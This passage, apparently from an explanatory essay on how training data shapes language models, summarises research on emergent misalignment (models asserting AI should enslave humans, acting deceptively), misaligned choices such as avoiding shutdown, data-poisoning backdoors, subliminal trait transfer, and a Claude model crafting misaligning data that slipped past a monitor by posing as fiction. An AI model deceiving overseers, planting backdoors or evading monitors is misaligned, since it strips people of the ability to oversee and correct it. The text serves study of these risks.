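The developer ricdomolm has since trained Talkie further, on 100,000 records of a software agent working on programming tasks (*talkie-1930-coder*). ricdomolm gave the same training to Talkie's "modern twin", a model of the same design that Levine and colleagues had trained on web text. Both models then tried to fix real software bugs from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified.

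| Pretraining text | Tasks solved after the same training in coding | Variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| English from before 1931 | 4.48% | ± 0.69 points |
| Modern web pages | 5.75% | ± 1.04 points |

Of 446 tasks, Talkie solved 20 on average and its twin about 26. Both scores are very low by current standards, and the gap is not much larger than the variation between runs. Still, Talkie did almost as well as its twin, even though only the twin had been trained on text about computers before this training. This shows that the amount of code in the pretraining corpus can be a poor predictor of skill after further training. It doesn't show that Talkie can program without having seen code, since the records used in this training contain a great deal of it.

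### Old text, old wording

Talkie also scored below its twin on ordinary benchmarks, although the two did about equally well on language understanding and simple number tasks. Removing questions that would make no sense to a reader in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Transcription errors may account for some of the rest. In a controlled comparison, models trained on raw machine transcriptions of old books learned only 30 per cent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions, and simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. A model trained on old text may therefore do poorly because of errors in the text, even if the relevant ideas were in its training data.

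Wording matters too. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on text from 1700 to 1913. They took HellaSwag questions about timeless activities such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth".

| Model | Latest training text | Modern wording | Old wording |
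|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2% | 40.0% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 51.2% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2% | 54.0% |

After the questions were rewritten, the modern models lost 7 to 12 points and two of the old-text models gained about 4, while Talkie's small gain could be due to chance. If the rewriting had only made the questions easier or harder, all the scores would have moved in the same direction. The result supports the milder claim that word frequencies affect benchmark scores, since the rewriting changed how the activities were described but left the activities much the same. But Qwen3-4B still had the highest score on the rewritten questions, even though their style was presumably rare in its corpus.

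### The Einstein test and leaked text

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a much more demanding test, which is to train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Hassabis would consider a system that passed to be artificial general intelligence, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

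Even a fair version of this test would be hard to interpret. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. If that model failed, the reason might be its size rather than a general limit of language models. If it succeeded, a sceptic could say that it had only combined ideas it had read. Einstein had published the idea that acceleration and gravity are locally indistinguishable in 1907, and the geometry of curved spaces dates from the nineteenth century.

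Later text leaking into a historical corpus is a more practical problem. Old books can have modern introductions or footnotes, and library catalogues can have wrong dates. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter their corpus for anachronistic word sequences, but an earlier, smaller version of Talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version contains some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

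Luo and colleagues measured such leaks with questions about 1,744 historical events. Their strict standard required the right year and correct details not in the question, while their relaxed standard required only the details.

| Model, after post-training | Events before the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, strict | Events after the cutoff, relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
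| TypewriterLM | 6.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

For TypewriterLM, 0.1 per cent is a single event. These rates probably understate how much modern text got into the training data, because a model that recalls only 6 per cent of the events before its cutoff would also miss most of the leaked ones. But some lucky guesses may count as leaks under the relaxed standard.

The team traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials. The catalogue gave the year each series began, so the filter let later volumes through. A few such volumes would be very unlikely to teach a model to program, but one page on general relativity could invalidate the Einstein test.

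Post-training can also introduce modern material into a model trained on historical text. Levine and colleagues used Claude to rate Talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and after this training a smaller version wrote in the style of internet lists. Luo and colleagues instead restricted TypewriterLM's example answers to words in the historical passages they came from, plus a short list of function words such as "the", though they used Claude to write some of the questions.

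### Naming a city from its distances

Inventing a name is a simpler way to ensure that a statement is missing from the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337", then asked it what City 50337 was. The answer was Paris, but no training example stated this, and the prompt contained none of the distances.

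Inductive out-of-context reasoning is called inductive because the model has to combine many examples, and out-of-context because those examples appear only in its training data.

Approximate real distances show why one example is not enough:

| Candidate | To New York | To Tokyo | To Lagos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 5,840 km | 9,710 km | 4,710 km |
| Madrid | 5,770 km | 10,760 km | 3,830 km |
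| London | 5,570 km | 9,560 km | 5,010 km |

Suppose the training data puts a hidden city, called City 50337, about 5,800 kilometres from New York. Paris and Madrid both fit. A distance of about 9,700 kilometres from Tokyo rules out Madrid, but London's distance from Tokyo differs from that by only 150 kilometres. Paris and London differ by 300 kilometres in their distance from Lagos, but Treutlein and colleagues added random errors to the distances, so even that difference is reliable only after several examples. They also left out every known city within 2,000 kilometres of the hidden one, so the model could not simply pick the city with the smallest distance.

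Five cities were hidden in this way, with 5,045 examples for each. The ten fine-tuned models named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. They also gave the right local food a 57 per cent probability when the other options came from neighbouring countries, a task that also requires linking the city to its cuisine. Their predicted distances to faraway cities were off by 283 kilometres on average.

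All five hidden places were very famous: Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. A model with a rough idea of the location and a tendency to answer with famous names would do well when asked for a name. A small town near Paris would be a harder test. But the models could also pick the right city in multiple choice when the wrong options were in the same country, so they had learned more than the general region.

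In another task from the same study, the model saw only the results of individual coin flips. If a coin lands heads 70 per cent of the time, a model that matches conditional frequencies will predict heads with a probability of 0.7. Saying that the coin is biased is a different task, because the training data never describes the coin. GPT-3.5 was not very accurate at choosing between biases of 0.7 and 0.8, which takes at least 122 flips to do with 90 per cent confidence. However, models trained on the more biased coin usually gave the answer 0.8 a higher probability than the other models did, which was enough to classify 22 of 24 models correctly.

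In another task, each variable was either 0 or 1, and the training examples showed only whether sums of these variables were odd or even. For example, if X1 + X2 + X3 is odd and X2 + X3 is even, X1 must be 1. If X1 + X2 is also odd, X2 and X3 must both be 0. GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent.

The models also learned 19 arithmetic functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, and could write a Python definition for most of the simple ones. They could do this even for functions with unusual constants, such as *x* + 883, so they were probably not just recalling familiar examples. They did much worse on functions that combined multiplication and addition. They also did poorly, though better than the baseline, when the outputs came from a mixture of two functions that the data did not name.

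GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that both models were tested on. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on them, the model essentially failed on the tasks involving cities, coins and hidden variables. Writing out its reasoning might have helped, but the test did not allow it. The failure suggests that the fine-tuned models inferred the answers gradually during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the problem when asked.

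These results show that a model can output a fact that no training document states. They are still consistent with the claim that models only combine what their training documents contain, because the model could already locate Paris and write Python, and it added the link between the new name and those existing abilities.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models can use facts from earlier training to explain examples they see later. For example, a model might read that a certain chatbot always answers in German, then later see some German answers and infer that this chatbot wrote them. The paper also discusses studies in which models could describe a behaviour they had been fine-tuned to show.

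Other experiments it discusses bear on Felin and Holweg's argument that a model has no way to determine who is right. In these experiments, models were trained on statements from reliable and unreliable sources, along with examples that agreed with the reliable ones, and they absorbed more from the reliable sources. A simple count of statements would not predict this effect, because it depended on whether a source agreed with the other evidence.

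### New problems and known methods

The training data also lacks solutions to newly written problems, such as the new olympiad problems that the commenter tibbar cited against the strongest claim. The usual reply is that models solve these problems by recombining known methods. This is probably true of much of their success, and it fits the finding by Ruis and colleagues that documents containing a method influence a model's answers to maths problems.

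Being limited to recombining known techniques is much less restrictive than it sounds. With 1,000 known techniques, there are 1,000⁵, or a million billion, ways to apply five in sequence, and almost none of these sequences proves anything. The training data contains the techniques but doesn't show which sequence is useful.

### Training on the model's own attempts

Reinforcement learning weakens the claim in a different way, by adding training text that no corpus contains. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more probable. In its simplest form, the method changes the parameters in the direction

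average of *r*(*y*) ∇ log p(*y*),

where *y* is an attempt, *r*(*y*) is its reward and p(*y*) is the probability that the model gave it. Pretraining follows the average of ∇ log p for text from the corpus. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, reinforcement learning therefore amounts to further training on the correct answers that the model itself has written. Those answers can include steps that no person ever wrote, and counts from the pretraining corpus leave them out.

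Pretraining still determines where this process starts. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 64 attempts, this gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 64 |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6.2% |
| 0.0001% | 0.006% |

In the last row, the model almost never produces a success to reward. A skill may therefore need some coverage in the pretraining corpus before reinforcement learning can improve it.

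In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial arithmetic problems that had the same structure but were set in different kinds of story. Reinforcement learning carried the models' reasoning over to another kind of story when examples of it made up about 1 per cent of the pretraining data, but not when pretraining had included almost no examples. Reinforcement learning also extended what the models could do, but only when the practice problems were slightly too hard for them.

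This relation between exposure and skill is closer to a threshold than to the steady rise Kandpal and colleagues found for facts. The 1 per cent figure comes from small models and artificial problems, so the threshold for a large model could be very different.

A model can learn a skill from exposure to its parts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught a model a set of invented functions that transform strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for applying two of them in a row. The model learned to handle new pairs of functions, and also longer chains than any it had practised. Ordinary next-token training on the same problems did not have this effect. The ability to chain functions also transferred to a different task, but only if the model already knew that task's basic operations.

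## How training sources shape a model's character

The shares of code, books and web text in a corpus predict a model's loss on each of them fairly well. A similar claim about character would be that a model takes on the values and manner of the kind of text most common in its training data. Text about AI is a good test of this claim, because an assistant is an AI system and the web contains many stories about machines that turn against people.

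Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed in their training data about AI. Each model was trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and then on about 50 billion tokens in midtraining, a late stage of pretraining that uses better data. One model was trained on the unfiltered text. For another, the team used a list of keywords to find documents about AI or sinister non-human minds, about 9 per cent of the corpus, and replaced them with other web text. The remaining two were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, such as news reports, textbook chapters and film plots, about AI systems facing high-stakes decisions. The AI behaved well in one model's synthetic documents and badly in the other's. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training data.

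The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and two possible actions. One action was misaligned, meaning it went against what an AI system's developers intend, for example by deceiving them or avoiding shutdown. In the prompt, the team told each model that it was an AI assistant. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action.

| Training text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Questions without |
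|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

For each question in the middle column, the team had generated about 2,800 documents of each kind about similar situations, so those models' training data closely resembled the test. The last column is a fairer comparison. Documents about well-behaved AI had just as large an effect there, while those about badly behaved AI had none. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so a score of 51 per cent suggests that a model has no preference, not that it favours misconduct.

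The amount of text doesn't explain the size of these effects. On the questions with matching documents, adding 1 per cent of good examples lowered the rate by 36 points, but removing 9 per cent of the corpus lowered it by only 14. Many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model's training data contained almost nothing about such situations. Placing about a tenth as much synthetic text only at the end of training also changed the base models' answers more than spreading the full amount throughout.

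All four models then received the same post-training on about 2 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With a further instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on unfiltered text still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. But the model trained on text about badly behaved AI now did better than the unfiltered one. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can correct bad behaviour more easily when a model has already learned to represent it. However, bad examples placed late in training caused a lasting increase in misaligned actions.

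This is good evidence that pretraining text affects how a model predicts an AI assistant will act. It is weaker evidence about what the model itself would do, since choosing between two written options is much simpler than carrying out a long task. The team also trained each model only once and did not use the reinforcement learning that leading developers now rely on.

### Political text and political answers

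Researchers can use models' political opinions to test the influence of training text that nobody wrote for the experiment. In an early example from 2023, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* found that BERT and its relatives were generally more socially conservative than GPT models. The paper tentatively linked this to the larger role of books in BERT's training data, but the two groups of models also differed in many other ways.

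In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) had language models label the political leaning of between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six datasets used to train OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Only about 5 per cent of the pretraining documents leaned left or right. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in the pretraining corpora and by factors of 4.5 and 6.3 in two post-training datasets. The real imbalance may be larger, because the labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones.

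The team also scored each dataset's position on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection:

position = (S − O) / (S + O)

To score training data on a policy, researchers subtracted the number of documents opposing it from the number supporting it, then divided by the total of the two. For example, 60 supporting and 40 opposing documents give a score of 0.2. To score the models, they asked about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, using 72 wordings and collecting 30 answers to each. The models' scores and those of their training data had an average correlation of 0.88. The correlation was already above 0.9 for the OLMo 3 base model, so the pattern was present before post-training.

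That is a strong correlation, but each figure is based on only eight issues. Correlation is also a poor measure of whether the model's opinions are as strong as those in the documents. If the documents scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues and the model scored 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, the correlation would be perfect even though the model was three times as one-sided as the documents.

The four pretraining corpora also had nearly the same positions, with an average correlation of 0.96, so counts from one corpus would predict the opinions of a model trained on another almost as well as counts from the model's own corpus. To show that the text causes the opinions, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models on corpora with different positions, much as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI.

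### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues trained finished models further on a small dataset (fine-tuning) to write code with security flaws. The models then also behaved differently on subjects unrelated to code. According to the paper's abstract, quoted in Willison (2025), a model trained this way asserts that AI should enslave humans, gives malicious advice and acts deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. Nobody could have predicted it by counting the opinions in the fine-tuning data, because that data consisted of code.

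*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect in three families of models, including one with only 0.5 billion parameters. Experts surveyed before the discovery was published found it highly unexpected. A commenter on the LessWrong post about the paper objected that the most striking rates came from hand-picked questions or from prompts that resembled the training data. The commenter noted that on cleaner tests, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers only 4 to 6 per cent of the time. The criticism of the headline figures is fair, but even a 5 per cent rate needs explaining if the training data was only code.

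In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Owain Evans describes two control experiments. Fine-tuning on secure code produced no misalignment. Fine-tuning on the insecure code, with the prompts changed so that the user asked for it and gave a reason, produced essentially none either. The original and changed datasets contained the same insecure code, so the amount of it can't explain why their results differed.

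The models still refused most harmful requests, according to Evans, so they had not simply lost their safety training. That made them different from "jailbroken" models, whose tendency to refuse had been removed.

### What kind of author would write this?

A common explanation is that the model infers what kind of character would produce the training data, then behaves like that character in other contexts. It could learn to make such inferences in pretraining because they help it predict text, since a forum troll and a nurse will continue the same sentence differently. Evans thinks a misaligned model of this kind is most likely playing a role, according to an interview summary by Zershaaneh Qureshi.

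Bayes' rule shows how this could work:

P(character | data) ∝ P(data | character) × P(character)

Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that an assistant is helpful rather than malicious. Suppose that a malicious assistant is five times as likely as a helpful one to add a flaw to code when nobody asked for one. Each training example of an unrequested flaw then multiplies the odds of malice by five. If the user asked for the flaw, both characters would write it, so the example leaves the odds unchanged.

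| Examples of flawed code | Odds of malice, flaw not requested | Odds of malice, flaw requested |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 5 | About 3 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 10 | About 9,800 to 1 | 1 to 1,000 |

Training doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but the account correctly predicts the result of changing the request. It also fits the results of a related technique, inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt asks for the unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports that a model trained on examples of cheating on a task does not learn to cheat if the training prompts asked for it.

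In one harmless example, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with outdated names from an 1838 book. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as then adopting a broad 19th-century persona. A list of birds contains no 19th-century views on other subjects, but a person who used those names would probably hold some.

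*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence from inside the models. It identifies patterns of activation that correspond to misaligned characters, and shows that adjusting them can increase or reduce the misbehaviour. Further training on about 200 harmless examples suppressed the misalignment caused by fine-tuning on insecure code. This quick recovery suggests that the fine-tuning had mostly changed which character the model used and left its knowledge of good conduct in place.

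The account also helps to forecast which datasets will cause bad behaviour. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as flattery and deception. Their best forecaster used a language model to read the data and rate how coherently the data pushed towards each failure. The most useful signal was the highest of these ratings, whichever failure it was for, and it had a correlation of 0.79 with the number of failures that appeared. We would expect this if the models had learned a general character from the data rather than one bad habit.

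Still, the forecaster was far from reliable. Given a case where a failure appeared and one where it did not, it rated the former as riskier about 80 per cent of the time. Leading models that made the prediction directly, without these separate ratings, were right at most 65 per cent of the time.

The account doesn't explain why a model adopts one character when several would fit the training data. Unrequested flaws in code could come from a careless programmer as easily as from a malicious one, but carelessness with code wouldn't lead to the view that AI should enslave people. Firm predictions would require an independent measure of how likely a model is to adopt each character.

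Tice and colleagues found no evidence that training on text about well-behaved AI protects a model against emergent misalignment, and *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic documents did not prevent the misalignment that follows from training on hacks. Bayes' rule offers a possible reason. If the documents made malice a thousand times less likely at the start, four or five more examples of flawed code would cancel that effect, and a fine-tuning dataset can contain thousands.

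### A preference hidden in numbers

Character inference works less well for subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2025. For example, a "teacher" model that prefers owls writes lists of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those lists then also prefers owls, although the lists never mention them. Harmful traits can pass in the same way. *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* (Hughes, 2026) reports that models picked up violent tendencies from data with no references to violence.

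Cloud and colleagues found that the trait passes from teacher to student only if the two models share an initialisation, which means they start from the same parameter values, usually because both are copies of the same model. The transfer therefore seems to depend on these shared parameters rather than on a clue in the numbers that any capable student could recognise.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters, *p* and *q*. The numbers it writes depend on *p* + 2*q*, and its preference for owls depends only on *p*.

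1. Training the teacher to like owls raises its *p* by 1. This also raises *p* + 2*q* by 1, so its numbers change slightly.
2. The student starts with the same parameters and learns only to match the new numbers. Gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its effect on the numbers, so *p* rises by 0.2 and *q* by 0.4. Together these raise *p* + 2*q* by the required 1.
3. Because *p* has risen by 0.2, the student now likes owls more.

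A student model with different starting values would use its parameters differently. If a higher *p* reduced its preference for owls, training on the same lists of numbers would have the opposite effect.

The same argument works for larger models, as long as the changes are small. Let δ be the change in the teacher's parameters and J the matrix that gives each parameter's effect on the outputs. The teacher's outputs then change by Jδ, and one training step moves the student in the direction JᵀJδ. To see whether this brings the student closer to the teacher, multiply it by δ:

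δᵀJᵀJδ = |Jδ|²

A square is never negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If the student starts from a different point than the teacher, its own matrix replaces one of the two Js, and the product can be negative.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, trained models on random numbers without a teacher model. They changed the models' stated favourite animal just by choosing which numbers to leave out of the training loss. The most effective numbers differed between models, and even between copies trained with the same recipe but different random starting values. Counting the numbers in a corpus therefore could not show what a model would learn from them.

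Shared initialisation may not always be necessary. The newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* summarises a later study in which hidden traits passed between different base models, even after the researchers paraphrased all the text. Paraphrased prose presumably still contains hints of its author's attitudes, which a different model could pick up. If so, character inference may explain that result better than it explains the result with lists of numbers.

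### When the count matters and the share does not

Researchers who study data poisoning, the deliberate planting of harmful training examples, long measured its strength by the share of the data that was poisoned. In 2025, Alexandra Souly and colleagues found that this share can be the wrong statistic. According to Clarke and colleagues' summary of the study, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, regardless of the amount of clean data. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

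A set of 250 documents makes up one in 40,000 of a corpus of 10 million documents and one in 800,000 of a corpus of 200 million. If only their share mattered, their effect should be one-twentieth as large in the second corpus.

Conditional frequency may explain why adding clean documents doesn't dilute a planted behaviour. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so in the training data the planted behaviour follows the trigger every time, however large the corpus grows. The model only needs enough examples to learn the connection. The result fits the mathematics of pretraining well, but it contradicts the idea that the most common text always determines what a model does.

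The share of poisoned data can still matter in other kinds of training. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work on training from people's preferences, where poisoning less than about 5 per cent of the data did not produce a backdoor that worked on every kind of request.

### Clean data that strengthens the effect

Clarke and colleagues found cases in which adding clean data makes a hidden effect stronger. In one, Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the team added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the student answered in German 72 per cent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never if it didn't. Training on twenty times as many lists from the German-instructed model, without the clean ones, raised the rate to 4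 per cent at most.

The explanation they propose is that the original 5,000 lists leave the cause of the trait unclear. Every example contains both the task of continuing a list and the name Michael, so the student can associate German with either one. It mostly chooses the task, which is the more prominent feature, and this has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the better explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple regression model:

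L = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

L is the fraction of the trait that appears when the prompt contains the name. *n*ₚ and *n*꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* describe how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the team's illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, the formula gives:

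| Clean examples | L, same task (*q* = 1) | L, unrelated task (*q* = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | 3% |
| 100,000 | 76% | 3% |

The team chose the formula's constants to illustrate the pattern, so the match between its 76 per cent and the observed 72 is not a real success. A better test was to replace the clean lists with general instruction data, which resembles the poisoned lists much less. This had no such effect. The formula is also clearly wrong to imply that poisoned examples alone can never teach much of the trait, because a Gemma model learned it from about 50,000 of them.

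Some results depended on factors that no statistic of the data captures, such as the optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into parameter changes. When the team trained the Gemma model on the same kinds of lists with a simpler optimiser, the model never answered Michael in German.

The effect also occurs outside subliminal learning. After training on 600 old bird names linked to a user named Michael, Qwen3-8B showed a 19th-century persona in 8.1 per cent of its answers to him. Adding 20,000 examples of modern names for other users raised this to 71.9 per cent, although the language model that judged the answers was lenient. A small network that classifies handwritten digits behaved similarly. Character inference could explain the bird-name result, but a digit classifier has no characters to infer, so an explanation that covers both results must be about which feature the training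 data singles out.

### What a filter can miss

Filtering by topic works best when the aim is to stop a model learning particular facts. Tice and colleagues cite studies in which thorough filtering of the pretraining data left models without knowledge of specific technical subjects. The data that shapes a model's character may not contain any keyword to filter on. For example, a search would find no hostile opinions in insecure code and no mention of owls in a list of numbers.

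Filtering out a topic also removes its good examples. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, adding such examples reduced misaligned answers far more than keyword filtering did, and doing both worked about as well as adding the examples alone.

A filter based on meaning can do better than a list of words, but it can also fail. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked a Claude model for training data that would misalign a small research model without alerting a monitor like the ones Anthropic uses. Claude could practise against the monitor and eventually succeeded, usually by disguising the bad behaviour as fiction or role-play. The team had deliberately made the test one-sided, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The result shows that such data exists, but not how often it would turn up by accident.

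If a dataset's effect depends on what it is mixed with, even a perfect judgement of each dataset separately would not be enough to predict the result. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, Qwen3-8B trained only on examples of requested hacks gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time when a prompt made the same request, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When clean examples were added to the training data, the rate reached 15.7 per cent. The rate under an ordinary prompt stayed near its original level, so a routine test of the finished model could also have missed the change.

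Methods that trace a trait back to its training examples, such as Concept Influence, can take the model into account, but they need a trained model. Chen and colleagues instead used their forecaster's ratings to remove examples before training. When they filtered UltraChat, a real dataset of training conversations, the resulting models usually gave fewer misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions, but did little better in open-ended conversations than models trained on all the data.
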